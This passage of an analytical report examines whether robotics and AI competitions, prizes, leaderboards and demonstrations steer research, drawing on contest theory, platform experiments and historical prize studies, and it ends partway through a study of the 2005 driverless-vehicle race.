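# How public competitions and demonstrations steer which robot and AI capabilities get built

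## What these events are and how they could steer research

Public competitions in robotics and artificial intelligence set many teams the same task and rank or pay them by the result. Public demonstrations show a machine to an audience under conditions that its makers choose. Governments, foundations, companies and universities have staged both for decades, partly to find out what machines can do and partly to get people to build machines that nobody was building. Organisers and journalists often credit these events with producing technologies such as driverless cars and image recognition. That credit is hard to check because sponsors tend to pick subjects that other people already find promising and might have pursued anyway.

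### Four kinds of event

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal or performs best by a deadline. The cash it pays out is called the purse. In 1996 XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs such contests, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams competed for this Ansari X Prize, and Mojave Aerospace Ventures won it in 2004. The US military's driverless-vehicle races of 2004 to 2007 also offered inducement prizes.

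A league is a contest that organisers repeat every year or season under rules that change over time, such as RoboCup, in which robots play football. A leaderboard is a public ranking of entrants or systems by score. It usually uses a benchmark, which is a fixed task with a scoring method. For the ImageNet leaderboard, the task was to name the objects in photographs. A public demonstration is a staged showing, live or on video. When Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip in 2017, viewers saw the takes the company had selected and could not tell how many attempts the robot had made.

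Real events mix these forms. ARC Prize (2025), a contest in solving abstract visual puzzles, had prizes, a live leaderboard and a new set of tasks that replaced the previous ones. Every contest also has a scoring rule, the formula or procedure that turns a performance into a rank or a payment. Entrants who want to win work on whatever the rule rewards.

The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, calls grants a "push" mechanism, because they subsidise research before anyone knows the outcome, and prizes a "pull" mechanism, because they pay for a finished result. A grant-maker has to judge who is likely to succeed, while a prize sponsor has to describe success in advance, which is often impossible for basic research. Jason Crusan, drawing on his experience at NASA, said at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) that fixed-price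 contracts work best when the agency can name deliverables and dates, and prizes when it can state a problem but needs others to find the solution.

Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel prizes, reward work already done. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, a briefing for the US Congress, separates them from inducement prizes because recognition prizes have no specific technical goal. They may still draw people to a subject, but a sponsor cannot aim them at a task.

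An inducement prize pays only at the end, so entrants need other funding until then. Williams cites the economist Paula Stephan's argument that academics may be able to compete only if the contest complements research they already have money for, or if they find an industrial partner. A contest can therefore steer how academics use grants from other funders.

### Five channels

An event could change what researchers do through money, people, attention, a shared measure of progress, or a new belief about what is possible, and each of these would leave different evidence.

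Entrants and their backers often spend more than the purse, and the ratio of their spending to the purse is called leverage. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a literature review by Challenge Works, a British organisation whose business is running prizes, puts the Ansari teams' spending at over $100 million, which gives a leverage of at least ten. Teams spend this much because winning also brings a seal of quality that helps them secure later work and investment. If a contest draws money to its subject, company accounts and investment records should show spending on that subject rising after the announcement, and faster than spending on comparable subjects.

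Not all sponsors mean the same thing by leverage. XPRIZE advertises "60x leverage per dollar", which matches its claim to have turned $519 million of prize capital into $31 billion of "economic and social value", a much broader measure than entrants' spending. Most of the $519 million also appears to be prize money that no winner has yet received. In *XPRIZE Water Scarcity*, a talk given for the foundation, Guyman said that a little over $150 million had been awarded and that over $361 million was still open.

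A contest's effect on who works on a subject is easier to trace. A researcher can compare the entry list with earlier publications and job histories to see who is new to the subject, then check five years later to see who stayed. ARC Prize's first stated goal is to increase the number of AI researchers exploring new ideas. Contests also move people already in a field between teams. At the National Academies workshop, Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University described a contest whose organisers invited the losers to advise the finalists, and over 40 per cent of the losers ended up working on a competitor's team.

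Publicity from a competition also reaches people who never enter it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Effective Methods across Federal Agencies* recounts how, after heavy news coverage of the Ansari award, philanthropists and other wealthy people began to offer their own prizes for solving a wide range of problems. Counts of news stories and web searches would measure the attention, but showing that it steered research would also require evidence that outsiders made decisions after the coverage and cited it as a reason.

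A shared measure lets rival groups compare results, and it can outlive the event that introduced it. According to a White House list of the benefits of prizes, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, a prize's success metrics can become "defining tools and standards" for a field. Evidence of this would be papers that still report the same score years later, while other tests fall out of use. A shared measure can also send a field in the wrong direction. Zorina Khan of Bowdoin College told the National Academies workshop that prizes leave judgements of value to administrators or panels, with no process for correcting their errors. Sponsors can partly remedy this by tying payment to sales, as a group of American electric utilities did for most of the $30 million it offered in 1992 for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification but failed to sell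 the required 250,000 units by 1997 and, as Williams reports, never received the prize.

People change their beliefs when someone does what they thought was impossible or far off. Williams classes the Ansari flight as a demonstration of feasibility, since the prize required proof that a private team could reach space, not a craft ready for customers. In this case, the relevant people are the investors, regulators and engineers who did not compete but changed their plans once they saw the result.

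Timing helps to tell the channels apart. Money and people can start to move on the day a competition is announced, but beliefs can change only once the result is known. Attention and belief are harder to separate, because a striking result affects both within days. A public demonstration can steer research mainly through these two channels, since it has no prize money and usually no agreed measure of performance.

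### What would have happened anyway

All of these traces can appear without the event having caused them, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the event. Williams gives the example of the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for a way of sequencing 100 human genomes in 10 days at under $10,000 each. Several firms were already investing in faster sequencing before the prize was announced. The sponsors may well have chosen the goal because it looked useful, which investors could also see. Even a winning entry would therefore have been little evidence of the prize's effect. XPRIZE cancelled the contest in 2013 because the industry was reaching the goal without it.

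Williams splits the problem into three questions: whether the technology would have been developed without the prize, whether the prize brought it sooner, and whether the prize made it better. The second may matter most in practice, because a prize that brings a vaccine several years sooner can save many lives even if the vaccine was certain to arrive. Counting how many prizes were won is not enough to settle any of these questions. Sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 inducement prizes on a list Williams consulted, which is consistent with the prizes having had a large effect or no effect.

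XPRIZE overstates the effect of its Ansari prize when it says the winning flight "launched the $596 billion commercial space industry". Companies had already been selling satellite services for decades, and Elon Musk had founded SpaceX two years before the flight. The prize may have had the much smaller effect of speeding up private crewed spaceflight.

A second difficulty is redirection, in which a contest draws effort from other work instead of creating new effort. Suppose 100 people enter a contest on robot hands, and 70 of them already worked on robot hands. The organiser can truthfully report 100 entrants, but the contest brought at most 30 people to the subject. If 20 of these left other research, perhaps on robot vision, and 10 were students or hobbyists who would otherwise have done no research, then robot hands gained 30 people but research as a whole gained only 10. If 5 of the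 30 would have switched that year anyway because the field was growing, the contest added only 25 people to robot hands.

The other 70 may also have changed what they work on. If each spends half the year on the contest's task, say picking up a cup, instead of other questions about robot hands, the contest has shifted 35 researcher-years of work within the subject. That is more than the 30 newcomers could supply in a year of full-time work. A count of people by subject would not show this shift.

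Whether redirecting people's work is a loss depends on what they were doing before. Challenge Works interprets the historical data as showing that prizes spur new activity without reducing innovation elsewhere. It stands to benefit from that conclusion, and it concedes that few studies contain a convincing counterfactual.

### Dual-use and safety-relevant capabilities

If contests steer research, it matters which capabilities they favour. A dual-use capability is as useful for harmful or military purposes as for civilian ones. A safety-relevant capability mainly reduces the likelihood or severity of harm from machines, for instance by detecting faults or stopping reliably.

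Safety and military usefulness can depend on the same capabilities. A vehicle that detects obstacles and brakes for them will kill fewer pedestrians, and an army needs the same ability before it can send a supply truck or an armed vehicle across country without a driver. In the United States, the overlap is partly a matter of law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department of Defense may award prizes for technology with potential application to its military missions, so a defence prize for a safer vehicle also rewards a militarily useful one. Even a dependable emergency stop could make a commander more willing to field an armed robot.

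In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and patch flaws in other software without human help. Patching protects whoever runs the software, but it requires finding flaws first, which also helps attackers. *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the winning system, Mayhem, later earned a $45 million contract for use across the US military's networks. It adds that China greatly expanded its state-run hacking competitions after the contest and now draws on them for talent and for its own cyber capabilities. China may have been responding to the American contest, but the timing alone does not establish this.

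### The growth of prizes

Discussions of prize growth usually start with 219 prizes, each worth at least $100,000, that the consulting firm McKinsey compiled in 2009. Inducement prizes made up 3 per cent of the prize money before 1991 and 78 per cent by 2007. Because these are shares of money, a few very large prizes could account for much of the increase. Williams cites McKinsey's estimate that prizes of all kinds totalled between $1 billion and $2 billion, after growing more than fifteenfold since 1970.

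Nobody seems to have repeated that count, and the newer figures mostly cover the US government. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gave every federal agency the power to run prizes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prize money offered under it grew from $247,000 in the 2011 fiscal year to over $37 million in 2018. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024) counts contests under all laws and lists 97 active in 2014 and 199 in 2022, though reporting is voluntary. Kempe's *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (2024) puts the combined prize money for 2021 and 2022 at $194.4 million. The government's contest website, which counts differently, listed $173.3 million for 2023 alone in its *FY23 Year In Review*. The median prize that year was $200,000 and the average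 almost $1.3 million, so a small number of big contests held most of the money.

Many federal prize challenges have little to do with machines. The GSA's *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), the official guide for federal managers, lists business plans and creative design among its types of challenge. In AI and cybersecurity, CSET counted 17 federal contests worth a total of $5.8 million in 2020 and 27 worth over $36 million in 2024. The Department of Defense provided about nine-tenths of the 2024 total.

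All these sums are tiny compared with other research funding. CSET puts the prize money from 814 federal contests between 2010 and 2020 at about $243 million, less than 0.02% of the $1.3 trillion in federal research spending. Many AI contests pay little or nothing. Codabench, a platform where researchers set up machine-learning contests, added 519 public contests in 2025, and its older sister site, CodaLab, added another 100. Participants received $269,000 in total that year. If events like these steer a field, they are unlikely to do it through prize money.

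### Kinds of evidence

In 2012, Williams knew of only one case study that attempted a counterfactual analysis, and it was unfinished. The most widely circulated claims come from sponsors and winners. For example, XPRIZE quotes Dave Masten crediting its competition for his firm's progress. His company won a lunar-lander contest and later a $75.9 million NASA contract. Masten knows how the prize affected his company, but he has no way to tell which lander NASA would have bought without it.

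| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Contest theory | How purses, rules and numbers of entrants should affect effort, given stated assumptions | Whether real researchers behave that way |
| Randomised experiments | The effect of a single rule, since chance decides which entrants face it | Effects on a whole field over years; most experiments are short and the tasks small |
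| Statistical comparisons | Whether patents, papers or newcomers rose more in subjects with a prize than in similar ones without | Whether the sponsor picked subjects that were about to grow anyway |
| Case histories | Who moved, when, and the reasons they gave | The counterfactual; writers also favour famous successes |
| League and leaderboard records | Progress on a stable task, and who took part | How much of the progress the contest caused, or whether it carries over to other tasks |
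| Histories of demonstrations | What an audience saw, and what funders and officials did next | How reliably the machine worked when nobody was filming |
| Sponsors' reports and winners' testimony | Entries, purses, aims and sometimes spending | Net effects; the totals usually include work that people would have done anyway |

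## What contest theory predicts and what experiments have found

Most economic theory about contests concerns how hard people will work for a prize. A smaller group of models covers what people will choose to work on, which matters more for the claim that contests steer research. Since about 2010, economists have tested some of these ideas on websites that run many programming contests under nearly identical rules.

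### When a prize beats a patent or a contract

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared three ways of paying for an invention. A patent lets the inventor charge a monopoly price for some years. A prize pays a lump sum and, in Wright's model, leaves the invention free for everyone to use. A research contract pays for the work itself. The best choice depends on who knows what the research will cost and what the result will be worth. A funder who knows both should prefer a prize to a patent, because the public gets the invention without paying a monopoly price. If only the inventors know, a patent does better, because they can drop ideas that nobody would buy and the funder does not have to guess how large a prize to offer.

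As Challenge Works summarises the paper, contracts suit incremental work that will probably succeed, while prizes suit problems of moderate difficulty for which capable researchers are scarce or hard to identify. Prizes also lead rival teams to duplicate each other's work and keep their findings secret, which a single contract avoids, and a larger prize makes this worse. Maurer and Scotchmer likewise reject any general ranking of these methods, which they say can only be compared within "specific creative environments".

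The sponsor of a robot contest seldom knows what the winning machine will be worth. Many modern sponsors therefore let winners keep their patents, so that the market adds to the reward and gives teams some reason to work on qualities the scoring rule leaves out. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, find that a sponsor that intends to use the invention does best to rely mainly on a follow-on contract, with cash as a supplement. The sponsor favours the inventor for that contract if the invention proves valuable enough, and handicaps the inventor otherwise. The Cyber Grand Challenge came close to this, since Mayhem's later military contract was worth far more than the $2 million its makers won in the contest.

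### How much spending a purse should attract

The standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, treats a contest as a lottery in which money buys tickets. Suppose n equally able teams compete for a prize worth V, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of everything the teams spend. A team that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect to gain

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

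It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the teams are alike they all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Putting this into the equation gives

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each team, and V(n − 1)/n for all the teams together.

Total spending is always less than the prize. For a $10 million prize, two teams would spend $2.5 million each, or $5 million in total, while twenty-six teams would spend about $370,000 each, or $9.6 million in total. A larger field brings total spending closer to the prize but leaves each team with a smaller budget, which is a problem if a working machine costs $2 million to build.

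Reported spending is far higher than this. The Ansari teams spent $100 million, ten times the purse, and Challenge Works reports a similar ratio for the $2 million Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge. McKinsey reported in 2009 that the purses in NASA's Centennial Challenges covered about a third of what it cost to win, not counting what the losers spent. Estimates for a single contest can also differ widely. In 2004, Schroeder put the ratio at 40 for the Ansari contest and 50 for the US military's first driverless-vehicle race. These figures probably count different things, and such estimates tend to cover famous contests.

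The gap may exist because teams compete for more than the cash. If B is the dollar value of everything else the winner gets, such as fame, investors, customers and a rich backer's satisfaction, the full reward is V + B, and the model predicts total spending of (V + B)(n − 1)/n. If 26 teams spent $100 million, the full reward must have been worth 100 × 26/25, or $104 million. Subtracting the $10 million purse leaves a non-cash reward of about $94 million.

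This calculation assumes that the teams are equally strong, care only about their average outcome and judge their odds correctly. It also assumes that only the winner receives B, and that teams cannot recover the money they spend and would not have spent it without the contest. The lottery formula is not needed to set a minimum for B. However the winner is decided, teams that judge their odds correctly will not enter a contest in which they expect to lose money. The full reward must therefore be worth at least the $100 million they spent, which puts B at $90 million or more.

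Teams may not judge their odds correctly, though. People who play this game in laboratories usually overspend, by a median of 72 per cent in Roman Sheremeta's 2013 survey of 30 experiments. If the Ansari teams overspent to the same degree, B falls to about $50 million. B depends even more on how much of its spending a team expects to recover. If a team expects to recover 50 cents of every dollar whether it wins or loses, by selling the engines and using the know-how elsewhere, each dollar really costs it 50 cents and B falls to $42 million. If it expects to recover 90 cents, B falls almost to zero. Schroeder's higher spending estimate, however, would raise B to about $406 million. The $94 million is therefore a very rough guide to what winning was worth.

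If the figure is even roughly right, doubling the Ansari purse to $20 million would have raised total spending by less than 10 per cent. The sponsor could have achieved the same increase by making victory about 11 per cent more valuable in other ways, such as through television coverage or introductions to buyers. A bigger purse doesn't reliably bring more publicity either. McKinsey found only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and how often it was mentioned online.

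One advantage of cash is that a sponsor can attach it to any task, while publicity depends on whether audiences like the subject, as they do rocket launches. A contest in detecting worn robot joints would have a small audience, and if it had no eager customers either, B would be close to zero. The model then predicts less than a dollar of spending for every dollar in the purse, so a sponsor who wants $10 million of work on such a task should expect to offer a purse of at least $10 million.

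### What teams choose to work on

A contest can attract plenty of effort but lead every team to try the same approach. Letina and Schmutzler, in *Inducing Variety* (2019), study a sponsor who does not know which technical approach is best and so wants the teams to try different ones. A line from 0 to 1, on which each point is an approach, can illustrate their argument. For a walking robot, 0 might mean that engineers program every movement by hand and 1 that the robot learns everything from data. The best approach is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, and the entry closest to it wins.

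Suppose two teams each choose a point between 0 and 1, the ideal is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, and the closer entry wins a fixed prize. If one team chooses 1/4 and the other 3/4, the better entry misses the ideal by 1/8 on average, which is the best the sponsor can hope for. Each team then wins half the time, but either could raise its chance to 62.5 per cent by moving to 1/2 while the other stayed put. Both end up at 1/2, where the average miss doubles to 1/4. Because the prize is the same for a narrow win as for a wide one, neither team gains by covering the cases in which its rival would fail badly.

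Paying teams by their margin of victory removes the temptation to choose an approach similar to a rival's, because a team then earns more the worse its rival does. In Letina and Schmutzler's model, an auction pays this way, since the team with the better invention can charge more for it. The cheapest design for the sponsor lets each team ask for either a low or a high price. Most robot contests instead pay fixed prizes by rank. On this theory, they should produce machines that are more alike than the sponsor would like, although the model covers only two teams and leaves out imitation from one year's contest to the next.

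Researchers also crowd into the same subjects. Suppose solving one robotics problem is worth $100 million and solving another is worth $60 million. Two firms can each work on one problem, with a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If they split up, the expected value of their work is $50 million plus $30 million, or $80 million. If both choose the bigger problem, at least one succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which is worth $75 million. But each firm expects $37.5 million from competing on the bigger problem and only $30 million from working alone on the smaller one, so both choose the bigger one. The second firm to do so adds only $25 million of expected value, and the other $12.5 million it expects to earn comes from its rival.

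Hopenhayn and Squintani, in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), model how this crowding develops over time. Researchers take on the most rewarding problems too soon, so the remaining problems are less valuable than they would be if someone coordinated the work. Bryan and Lemus, in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), show that firms also race towards easy projects and neglect those whose benefits go mostly to others. A prize cannot fully correct this, and a badly targeted one can leave society worse off than no prize. The right reward for an invention depends on what the researchers could have made instead, but a prize is based only on what they delivered.

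In the example, a prize of slightly more than $15 million for the smaller problem would move one firm there and raise the expected value of the work from $75 million to $80 million. The same prize for the bigger problem would move nobody, since both firms are already working on it. A prize of more than about $73 million for the smaller problem would draw both firms away from the bigger one, and the expected value would drop to $45 million. Like a prize for the bigger problem, a contest on a fashionable subject would attract many entries but change very little about which problems people work on.

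### Tests on contest platforms

Experimenters have mostly tested the models of effort, starting with how many competitors to admit. In the lottery model, each added rival makes everyone else try less, and some economists concluded that a sponsor should admit only two competitors. Others replied that when nobody knows how to solve a problem, each entrant is another independent try and only the best one counts. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani tested both arguments in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), using data from TopCoder, a website where programmers compete in timed rounds. In each round, several hundred people had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every room in a division the same problems and ranked people within their room. Some people signed up and never appeared, so room size varied more or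 less by accident, nearly always between 15 and 20. The researchers had 9,661 observations, each covering one room's scores on one of 645 problems.

Each extra rival lowered the average score by 4.6 points. The typical average was about 283, so going from 15 people to 20 lowered it by roughly 8 per cent. The best score in the room hardly changed overall, but the effect depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and had a fairly standard solution. On these, each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points, while on problems that combined several fields, each extra rival raised it by about 2.2 points. The difference between the two kinds of problem is fairly solid statistically, but the 2.2-point gain is small compared with its margin of error and could be zero. One of the mixed problems, about basketball tactics, shows what the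 researchers meant by uncertainty. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it, and one contestant wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently".

Only about a third of these contests paid cash. Extra rivals had much the same effect in the rounds without cash prizes, and TopCoder's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between rounds with and without them. Contestants were also competing for a public skill rating, which firms such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to obtain. The similar performance without cash fits the idea that contestants had a large non-cash reward, but it is weaker evidence than the result on rivals because cash prizes were not assigned to rounds at random.

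The lottery model wrongly predicts how the strongest competitors respond to more rivals. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (2015), Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 755 software contests to which the organisers had randomly assigned people. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, as the model predicts, but the most skilled did better. Models in which entrants differ in ability predict this pattern. A sponsor who wants one excellent robot may care more about how the top few teams respond than about how most teams do.

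In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested different ways of dividing prize money in a weekend contest in Mexico, run with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. The 184 participants, some alone and some in teams, had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to medical equipment. They were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one, the best entry won the whole $15,000. In the other, ten entries shared the same sum, with $6,000 for the first and $600 for each of the last six.

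The single prize did not put people off. About a third of entrants in each group submitted something, even though most, including the winner of the $15,000, said they preferred several prizes. Judges rated entries in the single-prize group almost 25 per cent higher for novelty, but found no clear difference in overall quality or in any of the other four criteria. The novelty result suggests that a large first prize encourages people to take risks. It needs repeating, because only 42 projects reached the judges and the result would have occurred by chance about 4 times in 100. Repeated contests may be different. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) found that after a winner-takes-all round, people who had won nothing put in less effort and produced less original work the next time, which gives a league that needs its losers to return a reason to spread its prizes.

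Showing rankings during a contest may encourage entrants or drive them away. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) used records of 57 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction contests, to model when teams submit another attempt and when they give up. The average total prize was about $30,000. In simulations, hiding the leaderboard cut the number of submissions by about 21 per cent and the best score by 1.7 per cent. Hiding it hurt strong teams the most, because they stopped once they had a good score and could not see that others had a better one. In about a fifth of the contests, though, showing the leaderboard lowered the best score.

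Lemus and Marshall then ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They put 220 students into 44 groups of five, gave each group ten days to solve the same prediction problem for a $50 gift card, and showed a leaderboard to half the groups. Those groups made about 32 more submissions than the others, a large effect given that the average across all groups was 24. Their best scores were also higher, by 30 per cent of the average best score. Lemus and Marshall treat the number of submissions as a sign of diversity, but they did not check whether the extra attempts used different methods. Students who copy a leading approach and adjust it slightly would also produce more submissions. The experiment is therefore evidence that leaderboards get more work done, but it does not show whether they narrow the range of ideas.

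Sponsors can also pay out some of the purse early. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) used the same 57 contests to simulate prizes for whoever leads at a set date or first reaches a target score. On average, the best simple scheme matched the performance of a single final prize while using 52 per cent of the money. In an experiment with student groups, giving 30 per cent of the purse to the first competitor to reach a target and 70 per cent to the final leader also improved results, by more than the model had predicted. However, Lemus and Marshall cite a two-stage laboratory contest by Klein and Schmutzler in which a single final prize raised effort by 41 per cent.

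Early payments could matter more in robotics, where entrants need money to keep going. XPRIZE's $100 million carbon-removal contest, for example, set aside up to $15 million for 15 teams after the first year. Such payments also affect which approach teams take, because a team that needs the money will choose whichever one reaches the first target soonest, even if another would go further in the end.

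Open contests also attract people from outside the field. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive, usually after their own laboratories had failed to solve them. More than 12,000 scientists took part and solved about three in ten of the problems. Scientists were more likely to submit a winning solution the further the problem was from their own field.

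The finding does not show that outsiders are generally better, because people chose which problems to attempt. A chemist will probably attempt a biology problem only if she already has a promising idea. The finding also makes these contests seem less useful for steering research. If the winner adapts a method she already knows, the company gets its answer quickly and she goes back to chemistry. That is ideal for a sponsor with a single problem to solve, but a sponsor who hopes to build up a new field needs people to keep working in it.

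### From software contests to robots

No experiment of this kind covers a contest in which teams spend years building machines. Challenge Works and DeepSeer's *Unlocking Smart Data* (2023), a literature review for the British government, found very few studies that could show what a different prize design would have achieved. How far the software results apply to such contests depends on what caused each result.

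The argument for admitting many teams when nobody knows the best approach probably carries over to robot contests, because it rests on simple probability and robot builders face more uncertainty than programmers with a 75-minute problem. But it requires the teams to try different things, and Letina and Schmutzler's model gives reason to doubt that they will. Extra tries are also much more expensive in robotics. Adding a programmer to a TopCoder room takes an hour or so of that person's work, while an additional robotics team may spend a million dollars on a machine that duplicates someone else's.

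The discouraging effect of rivals is harder to apply to robot competitions. A robot team can raise money, hire engineers or find a corporate partner, while a programmer in a timed round can only concentrate more or less. A large field may also attract press coverage that helps teams get those resources. In the lottery model, going from 10 teams to 20 cuts each team's spending by almost half, but each team would spend as much as before if the larger field also made winning 1.9 times as valuable. The TopCoder data can't be used to test whether this happens, because adding a person to a virtual room brings no publicity.

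Leaderboards work on Kaggle partly because teams can easily try again. The stronger teams in Lemus and Marshall's data made about 40 submissions each, and after each one, they and their rivals could see where they stood. A robot team may get one official run a year. If it learns in March that it is far behind, it may not have time to build another machine by June. The Kaggle model suggests that a ranking helps most when attempts are expensive compared with the prize, which would favour leaderboards in robotics, but no contest in the data had costs close to those of building a robot.

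The experiments also did not measure whether contests change what people work on. TopCoder's contestants spent an evening competing and Thermo Fisher's spent a weekend. The researchers measured the quality of what the contestants produced, but did not record what they would otherwise have worked on or whether they later changed subject. A doctoral student who spends three years on a contest robot, by contrast, gives up three years of other research and may stay in robotics for the rest of her career.

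## Statistical studies of what prizes changed

A few researchers have followed inventors and scientists for years after a prize and compared them with people or subjects that had none. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found just one study, on English farm machinery, that traced a rise in patents to inducement prizes.

### A century of farm-machinery prizes

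The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show in a different town almost every year and offered prizes for new ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other machines. It announced most of the prizes a year ahead, which makes them inducement prizes, and its engineers tested the entries on working farms. For *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011, revised 2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected the records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with more than 900,000 British patents. They sorted the machines into twelve categories and tested whether a category attracted more entrants and patents in years when the Society offered more for it.

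A rise in those years could be misleading, because the Society sometimes chose machines that inventors were already improving. In 1876 its representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia reported that Cyrus McCormick's American harvesting machines could now bind cut corn automatically. The Society responded by offering a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine, so the main invention came before the prize. Its judges withheld the medal in 1877 because no machine worked well enough, and gave it to an improved McCormick model in 1878.

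Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation instead of choosing subjects. It had adopted the rotation in 1855 because it had more entrants than it could test. The first year covered machines for tillage and drainage, the second machines for growing and harvesting crops, and the third machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Harvesting machines were therefore tested every third year whether or not inventors were busy with them, so a boom in harvesting patents that came and went on the same cycle would be hard to explain without the prizes. In 1868 the Society's own journal carried a complaint that good machines had to wait for their year, and the Society later went back to choosing subjects.

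During the rotation, each extra medal was associated with about 8 per cent more patents in its category, and a gold medal with 12 to 15 per cent more. Doubling the prize money was associated with only about 1 per cent more. Brunt and colleagues also counted the patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force after three years, because paying the fee suggests that the invention had some value. Each extra medal was associated with 18 per cent more of these patents, though the estimate is less certain once they allow for cash prizes offered at the same time.

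Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents in most of their tests covering the whole century. This is odd, because if the Society picked busy subjects outside the rotation years, prizes should look more effective in those years than in the rotation years. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because it gave inventors more time to prepare. But it also let inventors predict when their category would come up and delay a patent until then. Suppose a category would normally produce 100 patents a year, and inventors hold back 2.6 in each of the two years without prizes. The counts become 97.4, 97.4 and 105.2, so the count is 8 per cent higher in the prize year although nobody has invented anything extra.

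Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such delays. They also cannot tell how many exhibitors took out a patent only because they were about to show their machine to competitors. An Act of 1851 let people patent a machine after exhibiting it if they applied within six months of the show, which would also bunch applications around show dates. But fewer than a fifth of the entries led to patents, so the prizes may have prompted many inventions that the study missed.

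### Medals and cash

The average cash prize covered only about a third of the sale price of a single machine. Kudymowa and colleagues report published figures in which doubling the number of cash prizes in a category, with their average value unchanged, raised the number of entrants by 33 per cent. Raising the average value, with the number of prizes unchanged, was associated with slightly fewer entrants. Entrants seem to have wanted the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers. Median attendance at the shows was 100,000. This supports the earlier inference from the Ansari teams' spending that most of a prize's value can come from something other than the cash.

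Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money, but they compare the effect of adding one medal with the effect of doubling the cash, which are not equivalent changes. The Society also announced only 16 gold medals in the century, six of them for harvesting machinery, and often offered cash in the same category. Once the researchers account for that cash, gold medals no longer have a statistically clear effect on the number of entrants over the whole century.

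### Whether the farm prizes created new effort

Versions of the paper differ on how much of the rise in patents came from redirection, such as inventors giving up ploughs to work on reapers. The published abstract, which the blog post *Economics of Innovation* (2012) reproduces, repeats the 2011 working paper's wording that redirection "cannot" explain the rise. An online bibliography lists a different abstract under Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), according to which redirection explains part of it. That wording may come from another draft. The published version should take precedence, but its claim is stronger than the tests justify.

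Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation, 95 changed category. Prizes did not make them measurably more likely to switch into a category. The same was true of inventors who took out several farm patents, whether or not they entered the shows. Brunt and colleagues then repeated their analysis of patents using only inventors who had never entered. Among them, a gold medal was associated with 36 per cent more renewed patents, which the researchers interpret as a sign that inventors learned from the prize list where demand lay. The Society could also have given gold medals to subjects in which inventors were already active, since the rotation fixed when each group of machines had its turn but apparently not which awards the Society offered.

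The effects are also so small that a few inventors switching categories could explain them. The twelve categories had 40,944 patents over the century, or about 34 per category per year, so an 8 per cent rise is fewer than three extra patents a year in each. The average was probably lower during the rotation, when patents were expensive. A test based on 95 people who changed category could easily miss a few extra moves. It also covers only moves between types of farm machine, so an engineer who left railways to build reapers would count as new effort. The study is therefore weak evidence against redirection within farming and no evidence against redirection from other industries. Challenge Works's claim that prizes add activity without reducing it elsewhere presumably rests largely on this study.

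In a 2013 study that Kudymowa and colleagues review, Tom Nicholas examined prize competitions in Japanese prefectures between 1885 and 1911. Most of the prizes honoured existing inventions. Patents in a prefecture were about 11 to 15 per cent higher three years after a competition, with larger effects in less developed areas. Patents also rose in adjacent prefectures, whereas they would have fallen if the competitions had merely drawn inventive activity across the border. Nicholas estimated that the competitions cost more per extra patent than the patents were worth, although counting the gains in neighbouring prefectures made the cost look more reasonable.

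### Professors who entered the 2005 desert race

Only one of these studies concerns robots. In a 2021 dissertation at the University of Toronto, Sigurdson studied university researchers who took part in the US military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. They had chosen to enter, so he could not simply compare them with those who had not. He instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period.

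Suppose the professors who entered averaged 10 different coauthors a year before the race and 17 afterwards. The race may not have caused the whole increase of 7, because academics in general may have begun to work in larger groups. If similar professors who did not enter went from 10 to 13, an increase of 3, the estimated effect of the race is the remaining 4. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the race.

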